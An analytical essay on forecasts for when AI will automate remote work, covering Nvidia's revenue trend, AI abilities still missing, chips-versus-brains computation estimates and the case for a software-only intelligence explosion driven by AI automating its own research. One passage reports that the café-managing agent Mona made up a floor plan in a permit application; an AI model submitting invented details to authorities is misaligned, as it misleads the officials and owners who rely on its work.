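Nvidia's growth depends on customers who spend more on AI than they earn from it. Wiblin puts the industry's capital spending in 2026 at about $600 billion and estimates that the new data centres must bring in about that much every year to give investors a good return. Anthropic alone expects to incur $451.6 billion of its purchase and lease commitments by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That averages more than $100 billion a year, which exceeds its present run-rate revenue of $81 billion. Some of the demand is also circular, because Amazon and Alphabet both own large stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power. Ehsan points out that Anthropic spends some of the money they invest on their cloud services, which makes it hard to tell how strong demand would be without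 that investment.

If investors lost patience, Nvidia's revenue could fall even while AI kept improving, much as internet companies lost their funding after 2000. The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 is some evidence for this risk. On 4 December, after the report about OpenAI's revenue, Nvidia's shares fell by 8% and those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, by 12%. OpenAI was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even though it had lowered both its valuation and the amount it wanted to raise.

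But Forlini also attributes the fall to a Senate hearing with Nvidia's founder the day before, and other figures in the same article suggest that AI companies can still raise and hold enough money. OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three years at the $45 billion it expects to burn in 2026. Anthropic's shares were flat that day and 45% above the price it sold them for in November. So far investors seem to be choosing between AI companies more than abandoning them. A financing problem of this kind would slow growth suddenly, which fits the dot-com case better than Erdil's smooth curve.

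### Is revenue the right thing to extend?

Revenue may lag behind what AI can do, because customers need time to reorganise their work and AI companies can only sell as much as their chips can run. Chips seem to be the limit at present. Wiblin reports that the price of renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rose by 50% in the months after December 2025, although newer and better chips were available. A steady lag would not justify the shortest forecasts, because if revenue is three years behind ability, Erdil's date becomes only three years earlier. The objection is more serious if ability jumps suddenly, as people who expect AI to automate its own research believe it will, because past revenue would not show that the jump was coming.

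Nvidia's sales also measure what companies invest in AI rather than the work AI does. When Sharmake reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter called Nvidia's revenue a very bad proxy for this reason and said nobody should extend a trend without a theory of why it exists. Another commenter attributed the trend to chip factories switching from other customers to AI companies, and predicted that growth will slow between 2027 and 2033, when there is little capacity left to switch.

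Unlike Erdil's 30%, this explanation gives the slowdown a physical cause. In April 2025, Patel put AI's share of the most advanced chip production at about 5%, so switching the rest to AI chips could supply a little over four doublings. After that, AI would need new factories. Wiblin says the number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only 20% a year, which doubles it in about four years. Revenue and computation could still grow faster than that, because Nvidia could raise prices and better designs could get more computation from each factory.

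The wage bill may also be too high a threshold. Erdil's figure of $20 trillion a year assumes that when AI can do all remote work, customers will pay about as much for it as they now pay people. If AI did the same work for a tenth of the wages, $2 trillion a year would be enough. Nvidia's revenue is about two doublings below that. Even with growth slowing by 30% per doubling, it would get there in mid-2029, about 11 years before the same curve reaches $20 trillion.

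Revenue need not fall when work gets cheaper, because customers may buy more of it. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters, by Nolan's account, yet its revenue rose by $5.4 billion. Erdil's main answer is that AI will not be cheap at first. He expects that the last remote tasks AI learns will require at least as much computation as the brains of the people who do them now.

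## What AI still cannot do, and how much computation the remaining work needs

Erdil's view that the last remote tasks will need as much computation as a human brain is part of a wider argument that AI still lacks important abilities. He and Besiroglu count how often AI gained a major ability in the past, explain why ordinary skills should be harder for machines than impressive ones, and compare the computing power of the world's chips with that of its brains. Events since April 2025 have weakened the argument based on past abilities, while the one about ordinary skills has held up better. The comparison with brains can give almost any date from 2027 to 2049, depending on the inputs.

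### Counting breakthroughs

Besiroglu told Patel that over about ten years AI had learned to play complex games such as Go and Dota, then to use sophisticated language, and then to reason abstractly, write code and perhaps do mathematics. That is roughly one major ability every three years. Over the same period, training computation for the largest models grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten), or about three per ability.

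He then suggested that AI might still lack coherence over very long tasks, the ability to act autonomously, and a human-like grasp of images, sound and video. He thought computation could grow by another three or four orders of magnitude before its cost became a sizeable share of world output.

The forecast date depends on how many abilities AI still lacks, and on whether they come with time or with more computation. Suppose training computation grows tenfold a year for three and a half years, after which spending on it stays at a fixed share of world output. Wiblin estimates that the price of computation falls by about 30% a year in the long run. With economic growth of 3%, computation would then grow by only 47% a year, and a thousandfold increase would take 18 years instead of three.

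| Missing abilities in April 2025 | Date if one arrives every three years | Date if each needs three orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2028 | 2028 |
| 2 | 2031 | 2043 |
| 3 | 2034 | 2061 |
| 4 | 2037 | 2079 |

If AI lacks two abilities, the computation count gives a date close to Erdil's 2045. If it lacks one, the count agrees with the forecasts with short timelines, and if it lacks the three that Besiroglu named, the count gives a date about two decades later than his own. Counting abilities more finely doesn't help, because a forecaster who treats reasoning, coding and mathematics as separate abilities gets a faster past rate of progress but should then split the missing abilities too. The date depends on how much is left compared with the gains of the past ten years, and nobody knows how to measure that in advance.

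Patel objected that the remaining steps might need little computation, since turning a language model into a chatbot took only about 1% more, and teaching models to reason also seemed to take a small share. Besiroglu replied that such steps look easy only in hindsight. In 2015 a reasoning model would have required tens of thousands of chips and trillions of words of training text, which nobody had assembled. Erdil added that AlphaZero, which learned board games from scratch, had also looked like the start of general intelligence, but researchers who tried the approach on mathematics got poor results.

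Events have so far supported Patel's view on autonomy. Coding agents became good enough for substantial projects in December 2025, eight months after the conversation. The first reasoning models had appeared 15 months before that, less than half of Besiroglu's three-year interval. Wiblin knew of no progress on the supposed obstacles, such as agents' inability to keep learning on the job. His best explanation is that more data and computation made errors at each step rare enough for agents to complete long chains of steps. But these agents work best in software, so it is too early to remove autonomy from the list of things AI still cannot do.

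### Why ordinary skills may be harder

Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. Computers could multiply 100-digit numbers long before they could recognise a cup. Besiroglu explains this by evolution. Evolution has had little time to improve people's brains for advanced language, which is perhaps 100,000 years old, or for chess, which is far younger and brought little advantage in survival. People are therefore bad at such tasks compared with what is possible, and a machine can overtake them without being very good. But evolution has worked on movement, perception and the pursuit of goals for hundreds of millions of years.

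In his podcast with Barnett, Erdil also argued that if people differ little in a skill, evolution has probably optimised it, and it will be hard for machines to match. Chess is his example of the opposite case. A club player has an Elo rating of about 1200 and a world champion about 2800, a gap at which the weaker player would expect to score one point in 10,000 games. By Erdil and Barnett's account, chess programs needed about 100,000 times as much computation to get from the lower level to the higher. Human brains are all of similar size, and no two healthy people differ 100,000-fold in how much food they need, so evolution can't have optimised chess if people's skill varies that much.

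Erdil calls this a tendency with counterexamples. The tendency is also hard to reconcile with a long, gradual timeline, because if nearly everyone can organise a week's work about equally well, an AI that reaches the level of the worst human organiser needs little further improvement to pass the best. AI could be useless at such work for years and then overtake people quickly.

Moravec's paradox is most convincing for physical skills, which remote work doesn't need. Patel argued that long-term planning separates people from other animals, so it should be a recent skill and easy for AI. Erdil answered that animals already pursue long-term goals and have most of the abilities a worker needs. He attributed people's advantage to language and culture, which let each generation learn from much better data.

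Neither of them can settle how old planning is, and the paradox explains nothing if its supporters call every skill "recent" once AI has mastered it. But Erdil committed himself in advance. He said in 2025 that in about five years models had gone from worse than the weakest human programmers to among the best at contest programming, while their ability to act on plans had improved far more slowly. Claude could tell a stuck player how to get through a cave in the game *Pokémon Red*, but took about 72 hours to do it itself.

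### Mathematics

Erdil also said in April 2025 that he had never seen a reasoning model produce a mathematical concept that seemed even slightly interesting to a mathematician. He found this remarkable because the models contained so much knowledge, yet never produced a connection between similar things in different fields. Patel pointed out that reasoning models had existed for only six months.

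Erdil's remark is now out of date. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. Wiblin explains that the proof used a technique from a very different branch of mathematics, which is the sort of connection Erdil had found missing. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about the difficulty of a logic problem on which many other results depended. Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, so people could understand and build on the idea. A month later OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, when many researchers had expected 2 (Andreas Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4,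 OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026).

A narrower doubt remains, which is that an AI that solves famous problems may still be poor at inventing theories. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners accept that AI can solve major problems, but say that mathematicians solve problems to understand. Erdil had asked for much less in 2025, when he would have accepted a curiosity fit for a Sunday magazine.

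These proofs are little reason to expect AI to automate all remote work sooner. Moravec's paradox predicts that AI will automate mathematics early, and Erdil had already argued that mathematics is only one of perhaps hundreds of inputs to technological progress. The proofs do more to weaken Besiroglu's claim that models were far from automating AI research. He gave the lack of new conceptual schemes in mathematics as an example of why, and that example no longer holds.

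### Unfamiliar games and computer use

Besiroglu said he would change his mind substantially if an AI downloaded a game released after its training ended, with no tutorials online, and played it to the end. The nearest public test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions. In March 2026, people could solve all of them, while leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

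That meets the part of Besiroglu's condition about unfamiliar rules, but not the part about length and complexity. A commercial game can take dozens of hours and involve fast-moving three-dimensional scenes, so an AI could pass ARC-AGI-3 and still lose track of its aims halfway through one.

Models have also become better at using ordinary software. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took roughly 40 minutes a task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. In April 2025 Erdil thought computer-use systems couldn't book a flight properly, but he expected them to do so by the end of that year. He also said this would matter little, because even a travel agent spends only a small part of the day booking flights. High scores on separate tasks don't show whether AI can choose the tasks, put them in order and notice when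 a plan has failed.

### A café, a shop and office work

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company, tests this by putting AI agents in charge of real businesses. Mona, an agent that uses Google's Gemini, manages a café in Stockholm, and Luna, which uses Anthropic's Claude, manages a shop in San Francisco. People do the physical work.

Mona set up the café well but managed it less well from day to day. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff and secured permits for outdoor seating, although Wiblin adds that it made up the floor plan for the seating application. Once the café was running, Mona ordered too much bread on some days and missed the order on others. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, and 120 eggs that the café had no way to cook. The café's stake of 300,000 kronor, about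 $28,000, fell by 93.8% in under three months, according to *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026). *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that in November the café still made fewer than ten sales on most days.

The shop managed by Luna, an AI, started with $100,000 and had $60,000 left after about five months, according to press reports collected in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). A clerk there called Luna a "decent manager" but said he felt almost as if he were running the store himself. In August, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten the staff policy it wrote, according to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026).

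The losses are weak evidence, because many new cafés fail under human managers too and no person ran the same businesses with the same money for comparison. The memory failures are more informative. Andon Labs attributes Mona's repeated orders to its limited context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. When an old order drops out of the window, the agent can no longer take it into account. Besiroglu listed coherence over long periods among the abilities AI lacked, and these failures suggest that AI still lacks it.

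Office work is closer to what Erdil is forecasting. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI can complete real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, videos and data analysis, at least as well as a paid professional, as judged by human evaluators. When the test came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a success rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, about six times higher, though some of the gain comes from better software around the model.

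AA-Briefcase, a benchmark that Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in June, gives AI models projects that would take an office worker weeks. The models must find what they need among thousands of emails, chat messages, transcripts and data files. The Decoder reports that the top model, Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of tasks, and that no model met even half of the criteria on 31 of the 91 tasks. Weaker models missed whole files or produced unusable work, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details scattered across several documents.

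A score that requires perfection can make AI look further from success than it is. If a task has 30 independent criteria and a model meets each one 90% of the time, it meets all of them on only 4% of tasks. Raising the rate for each criterion to 97% would increase that to 40%. The 3% figure could therefore rise quickly. It is also already old, because Artificial Analysis now ranks a September 2026 version of Fable behind a dozen other entries. That ranking compares models with one another and does not measure how many projects they finish.

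### Work that AI can check for itself

AI does best where it can test its own output. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research describes how large this effect is in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE [software engineering] tasks* (2026). The AI writes tests, then revises its program until it passes. Mistakes along the way do little harm because the tests reveal them.

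In March 2026, Greenblatt estimated that AI succeeded half the time on software tasks that would take a person between a month and several years, provided the tasks were easy to check and needed no new ideas. That is about 20 times the task length METR measured on its own software tasks, which are harder to check. He had expected it to be four times as long. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, AI managed only a third to a half of METR's length.

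Greenblatt saw the same contrast in his own trials. In two large software projects, AI did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work. On a hard AI research problem, it made a few days' to a little over a week's progress, because it was bad at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. He thinks this kind of judgement is improving substantially more slowly than AI's general ability to act on its own.

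He nevertheless shortened his timelines, nearly doubling his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 to just under 30%. For remote work as a whole, the contrast supports Erdil's view more. No test suite can check a lawyer's advice or a manager's choice of strategy, and the results may take months to appear. Companies also can't easily train models on work they can't check automatically.

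### Is the gap closing?

Everyone in this debate agrees that AI is worse at messy work than at tidy work. The date of full automation depends on whether that gap is shrinking, which Wiblin regards as one of the most important open questions in forecasting AI's effects. The question is hard to answer because tidy and messy tasks have no common scale.

Vending-Bench 2, which simulates a vending-machine business, illustrates the problem. AI models start with $500. In 2025 they finished with about $1,000, and by July 2026 with about $10,000. The benchmark's creators think a good human player could make more than $60,000. AI has covered 15% of the distance from $1,000 to the human level if progress is measured in dollars, but 56% if it is measured in doublings. Judging by the first figure, AI still seems far behind, but judging by the second, it could catch up within a year. Some recent models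 also scored lower because their developers had trained them to avoid cut-throat tactics, so scores depend partly on a model's ethics as well as its ability.

Greenblatt measures every kind of software task by how long it takes a human, which allows a rough comparison between them. The ordinary tasks that AI could complete at AI companies were two to three times shorter than the METR tasks it could complete, and he saw no sign that this factor was growing rapidly. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, as Wiblin reports, AI's performance on ordinary tasks lagged its performance on METR's by only four to six months. Its performance on easily checked tasks was about 17 months ahead of its performance on METR's.

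If the factor is constant, AI progress on messy work would lag progress on tidy work by a fixed time, which would be evidence against long timelines. But these are still software tasks at companies that have worked hard to automate them. No similar data series exists for running a café or advising a client.

### Comparing chips with brains

Even if AI learns all these skills, the world may not have enough chips to use them everywhere. Erdil expects AI to need so much computation at first because models still learn less from each example than people do, and because their speed advantage shrinks as tasks get harder. He says computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at writing research reports. A natural estimate for the date of full automation is therefore when the computation available to run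 AI exceeds that of all human brains.

He measures computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. His calculation runs as follows:

1. In 20 years, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP if price trends continue.
2. Spending of $10 trillion a year, which he calls generous, would buy 3 × 10³³ FLOP a year.
3. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is about 10²⁶ FLOP per second.
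4. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per brain, eight billion brains perform about 8 × 10²⁴.

In 2045, chips would have about 12 times the computing capacity of all human brains combined. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data-centre chips could perform about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP per second in 20 years would require growth of about 66% a year, and at that rate chips would overtake brains in 2040. Erdil leaves the 12-fold margin because the spending is so large and because AI may turn out to be less efficient than a brain.

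The figure for one brain is very uncertain. The table shows how the date depends on that figure, first on Erdil's path and then if computation triples every year, which is Wiblin's estimate of the current pace.

| FLOP per second in one brain | Chips match all brains, growing 66% a year | Chips match all brains, tripling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2030 | 2027 |
| 10¹⁴ | 2035 | 2029 |
| 10¹⁵ | 2040 | 2031 |
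| 10¹⁶ | 2044 | 2034 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2049 | 2036 |

Much of the last column is too expensive to be feasible. If prices fall by 30% a year, tripling computation every year requires spending to grow 2.1-fold annually. Customers spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's chips in 2024, so they would have to spend about $3.6 trillion a year by late 2029 and $17 trillion by late 2031. The 2031 figure is well above even Erdil's generous budget.

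But his threshold is probably too high for his own milestone. Automating remote work requires replacing remote workers, not all eight billion people. Suppose half a billion people do remote jobs, which implies an average wage of $40,000 given his $20 trillion wage bill. Using the same estimate of computation per brain, their brains together perform 5 × 10²³ FLOP per second, which chips would match in 2034 on the slower path. The argument is therefore a reason to doubt automation in the next few years, but it supports 2045 only with the further assumption that AI uses computation much less efficiently than people do.

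Erdil supports that assumption with revenue data. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which he estimates is about as much as a human brain. In 2025 the AI industry earned roughly $10,000 a year for each H100 or its equivalent, about the same as world output per person. Revenue per H100 had not risen since ChatGPT was released, even though models had improved enormously, and he thought it might fall by 2030.

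Revenue per chip has probably fallen. If the world's AI computing capacity has tripled every year since the end of 2024, it now equals about 33 million H100s. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue of $131 billion comes to about $4,000 per H100. Other companies' AI revenue would raise that figure, but the industry would need $330 billion a year to get back to $10,000. The estimate is rough, because many of these chips train models instead of serving customers and the price of renting an H100 has gone up. Still, there is no sign of the jump in revenue per chip that we would expect if each chip could already do the work of several people.

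### What AI costs compared with people

AI looks far cheaper than that when measured task by task. Wiblin cites a Redwood Research analysis which found that AI completes METR's tasks for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has stayed roughly constant as the tasks have grown longer. He had believed that AI was on course to become more expensive than people, but he withdrew much of that argument when the analysis appeared.

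The philosopher Toby Ord argued that much recent progress comes from letting models use more computation for each answer, which leaves users with a lasting cost. Epoch AI replies that the cost doesn't last, because the price of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. Ord compared only models that were the best available when they came out, and smaller models later match their performance at a lower price.

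This evidence counts against Erdil's expectation that AI would lose its cost advantage as it took on harder work, at least in software. At 3% of wages, AI could do $20 trillion of remote work for $600 billion a year, only about 30% more than Nvidia's current annualised revenue of $463 billion. But the 3% comes from tasks that AI completed, which are likely to be the cheaper ones, and all of them are the kind of work AI does best.

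Costs for messier work are harder to interpret. According to Tuutti, Mona's AI usage costs at least as much as the Stockholm café takes in on many days. But the café makes fewer than ten sales a day, so a human manager's wages would also exceed its revenue.

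## Whether automating AI research would speed up everything else

Erdil assumes in both his revenue curve and his comparison of chips with brains that people will keep setting the pace of AI progress. Forecasters who expect AI to take over AI research in 2027 disagree. They think AI will then speed up its own development so much that within months or a few years it will gain the abilities it still lacks, such as long-term planning and ordering the right amount of bread.

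### The feedback loop

The argument has four steps:

1. AI becomes able to do an AI researcher's job: proposing ideas, writing the code, running experiments and interpreting the results.
2. An AI company runs many copies of it, and they find better algorithms and training data.
3. The better software gets more out of the same chips. If efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers or train smarter ones.
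4. The larger and more capable workforce finds the next improvement sooner, and the cycle repeats.

If automating AI research makes progress accelerate rapidly while the stock of chips barely grows, the result is a software-only intelligence explosion. It could happen quickly because it doesn't require building new factories first.

A weak version of the loop already exists. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give the example of AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind that found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1%. But each improvement makes the next harder to find, because researchers use up the easy ideas first. The loop speeds up only if research effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

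### The threshold for acceleration

Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. The next doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last one. Meanwhile, the last doubling has given the company twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. So each doubling takes

2^(1/*r*) / 2

times as long as the one before. If *r* is exactly 1, the ratio is 1 and progress continues at a steady pace. Above 1 it accelerates, and below 1 it slows down.

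With *r* = 2, the work per doubling rises by a factor of 1.41, so each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before. With *r* = 0.5, the work rises fourfold and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| Doubling of software efficiency | Time if *r* = 2 | Time if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months |
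| Second | 4.2 months | 12 months |
| Third | 3 months | 24 months |
| Fourth | 2.1 months | 48 months |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | 96 months |
| All five | 17 months | 15.5 years |

In the first case, even an infinite number of doublings would take less than 21 months. Infinite doublings are impossible, so *r* would have to fall at some point, perhaps because software was approaching the limit of what a chip can do. The explosion could still be very large before then.

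Whitfill and Wu use a slightly more general model in which *r* is λ/(1 − φ), where λ measures how much researchers duplicate each other's work and φ measures how past progress affects the search for new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu studied the same fraction with Anson Ho in a 2024 survey of methods. Whitfill and Wu report that the three found it possible that *r* exceeds 1, but that the evidence was imperfect and varied between fields. Erdil doubts the explosion mostly because of what the simple model leaves out.

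### Erdil's three objections

Erdil first argues that a researcher's job is as messy as other jobs, and that people underestimate this when they think only of writing code and reasoning about results. AI research should therefore be about as hard to automate as remote work in general. If so, AI would start to speed up its own research only when it could already do most remote work, too late to make the automation of that work come sooner.

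Two equally hard jobs can be automated at different times. AI companies will try to automate their own research before accounting, and they have more data and expertise about research than about any other job. Programming is a precedent, since AI companies worked on it early and AI agents now do it better than they do most office work.

Partial automation may not be enough, though. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks, all required, some of which only people can do. Better technology makes AI researchers more efficient and also shrinks the share of tasks left to people. If it shrinks that share too slowly, those tasks limit how fast research can go. For example, if people must still do a tenth of the work and can't do it any faster, research can speed up at most tenfold, even if AI does everything else instantly.

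Erdil's second objection is that AI research needs experiments and data as well as thought. A company that did many times more thinking with the same chips and data would soon run short of both. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists similar bottlenecks and distinguishes the computation used for experiments from that used to train models and run AI researchers.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each combination of the public training methods and public datasets of 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. This supports Erdil's view if better data means collecting more from the world, but less so if it means filtering what companies already have, which is software work that AI could do. The experiments also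 used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, a tiny fraction of what a leading model needs.

His third objection is that many important algorithms help large models a lot but small ones only a little, so past progress in software may have depended on the growth in chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each word. In his example, the design makes computation 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP.

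Davidson agrees that this counts against an explosion, but he thinks the effect is small. Suppose a company compares this year's methods with those of six years ago, using today's amount of computation. This measures every algorithm found in between at today's scale, which exaggerates how much researchers had achieved when they found it. If the company compares methods every few months instead, it measures each algorithm at roughly the scale researchers were using when they found it. Davidson guesses that companies compare methods this often, and he asks them to publish the data that would show whether he is right.

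### A 10% chance, and a slower alternative

Erdil admits that his three arguments "are not very strong". He gives about a 10% chance that, within ten years of April 2025, algorithmic progress will run ten times faster for at least a few consecutive months while the world's stock of AI chips no more than doubles. He says an explosion is about as likely as not if his objections fail. Together, these estimates imply that he gives the objections roughly a 20% chance of failing.

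He thinks a broader acceleration is quite plausible. AI would automate much of the economy, and people would reinvest the extra output in chip factories, power, data and research, so that everything AI progress needs would grow together. A fast-growing world economy could achieve this, unlike simulated researchers in a single data centre. But it would come too late to bring forward his forecast date for automating remote work.

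### Can more researchers make up for too few chips?

The second objection depends on how well labour can replace computation. Whitfill and Wu describe this with a formula that economists call a constant-elasticity production function:

*F* = [γ*K*^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ)*L*^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

*F* is the effective research effort, *K* is the computation available for experiments, *L* is the combined labour of people and AI, and γ is the weight on computation. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes *K*^γ × *L*^(1 − γ).

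The table shows how much research effort rises if labour grows and computation does not, with equal weights (γ = 0.5).

| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and computation is below 1, the two are complements, and the supply of chips caps research effort. An endless explosion would then require φ above 1, meaning that ideas get easier to find as the field advances. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

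The ceiling can still be high. With σ = 0.5 it equals 1/γ, so if computation's weight, γ, were only 0.1, enough labour could raise research effort tenfold. Erdil's 10% is for a tenfold acceleration lasting a few months, which could happen even if an endless explosion could not.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If a 1% fall in this relative price leads companies to raise computation per employee by more than 1%, σ is above 1. The first estimate was 2.58, which implies that labour and computation are good substitutes.

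Whitfill and Wu's second estimate accounted for the growth of the models. Each arithmetic operation became cheaper, but the price of an experiment on the scale of the newest model rose faster than wages. When they counted the number of such experiments a company could run instead of its raw computation, they estimated σ at −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. More labour would then add almost nothing without more experiments. Better algorithms don't help here, because they increase the effective computation available for experiments and the effective computation of the newest model in the same proportion, so the number of experiments a company can run at that scale stays the same.

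The data can't show which estimate is right. They cover only 27 company-years, and nobody outside the companies knew how much computation went to research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training computation, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong because this assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance. The first estimate also depends on how computation prices are calculated. When they used another method, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of 1, although they call the result qualitatively similar.

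AI might also ease the bottleneck by learning more from small experiments. If a researcher can predict a method's full-scale performance from a test a thousandth of the size, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful tests. This would change the conditions for an explosion if AI kept getting better at such predictions, but not if it only matched people.

### AIs faster and smarter than any person

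Greenblatt replied that Erdil's essay leaves out AIs much faster and smarter than any human. He imagined a civilisation in which the cleverest person was only as clever as today's median person and every brain ran 50 times slower. Its technology, he argued, would surely advance much more slowly than ours. By the same reasoning, AIs that ran 50 times faster than people and surpassed the best humans by as much as the best humans surpass the median should make many fields advance much faster. At that speed, a few hundred thousand copies would do the work of over ten million people, before counting the further benefits of greater intelligence and speed.

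In the thought experiment, slowing research labour can have a much larger effect than speeding it up by the same factor. With σ = 0.5 and equal weights, slowing all research labour 50-fold cuts research effort to 4% of its present level, but speeding that labour up 50-fold less than doubles research effort. Someone who believes chips are the bottleneck can therefore accept the first half of Greenblatt's argument and reject the second.

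Another participant in the discussion asked why today's mix of labour and chips would happen to be so close to the point where extra labour stops helping. AI companies presumably divide their budgets so that an extra dollar on staff helps about as much as an extra dollar on chips. That suggests both still help at present, but we can't infer much from it about the effect of a 50-fold change.

Erdil expects AI to become more productive than people eventually, but not as soon as it can do all remote work. Greenblatt replies that companies won't wait for that point. They could already pay extra to run a model more than ten times faster, and would do so first where speed is most valuable, as in AI research. Starting with AI research also avoids much of Erdil's argument about chips and brains. If one H100 matches one brain, as Erdil estimates, 100,000 AI researchers would need 100,000 H100s, or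 0.3% of the roughly 33 million the world may now have. There would therefore be enough chips to run the AI researchers, though chips for their experiments may still be scarce.

### Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled

Until November 2026, outsiders had little evidence from inside AI companies about whether AI had started to speed up its own development. That month METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its team had spent 11 weeks at the company, working the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time jobs. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

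METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

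The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this could be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier results, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training computation is not the cause, though it thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which matches 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74.

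Outsiders can't check the 80% because Anthropic used its right to redact confidential information on most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR took no payment, but Anthropic invited it in while preparing to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The evidence of steady acceleration also depends on the scores of Anthropic's internal models, which outsiders can't test. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models' scores alone could show a single jump, with the same pace before and after it.

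AI progress has also nearly doubled its pace before, without AI researchers. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration of 90% to April 2024, about when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. People invented both methods. This precedent makes a doubling less remarkable. However, METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, so Anthropic's recent doubling comes on top of most of the earlier one.

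### OpenAI's sevenfold break

On 22 November, OpenAI released a different kind of evidence. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), contains a record of pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large amount of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the loss is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. A perfect model would score 0, and one that always gave the right token a 50% chance would score 0.69.

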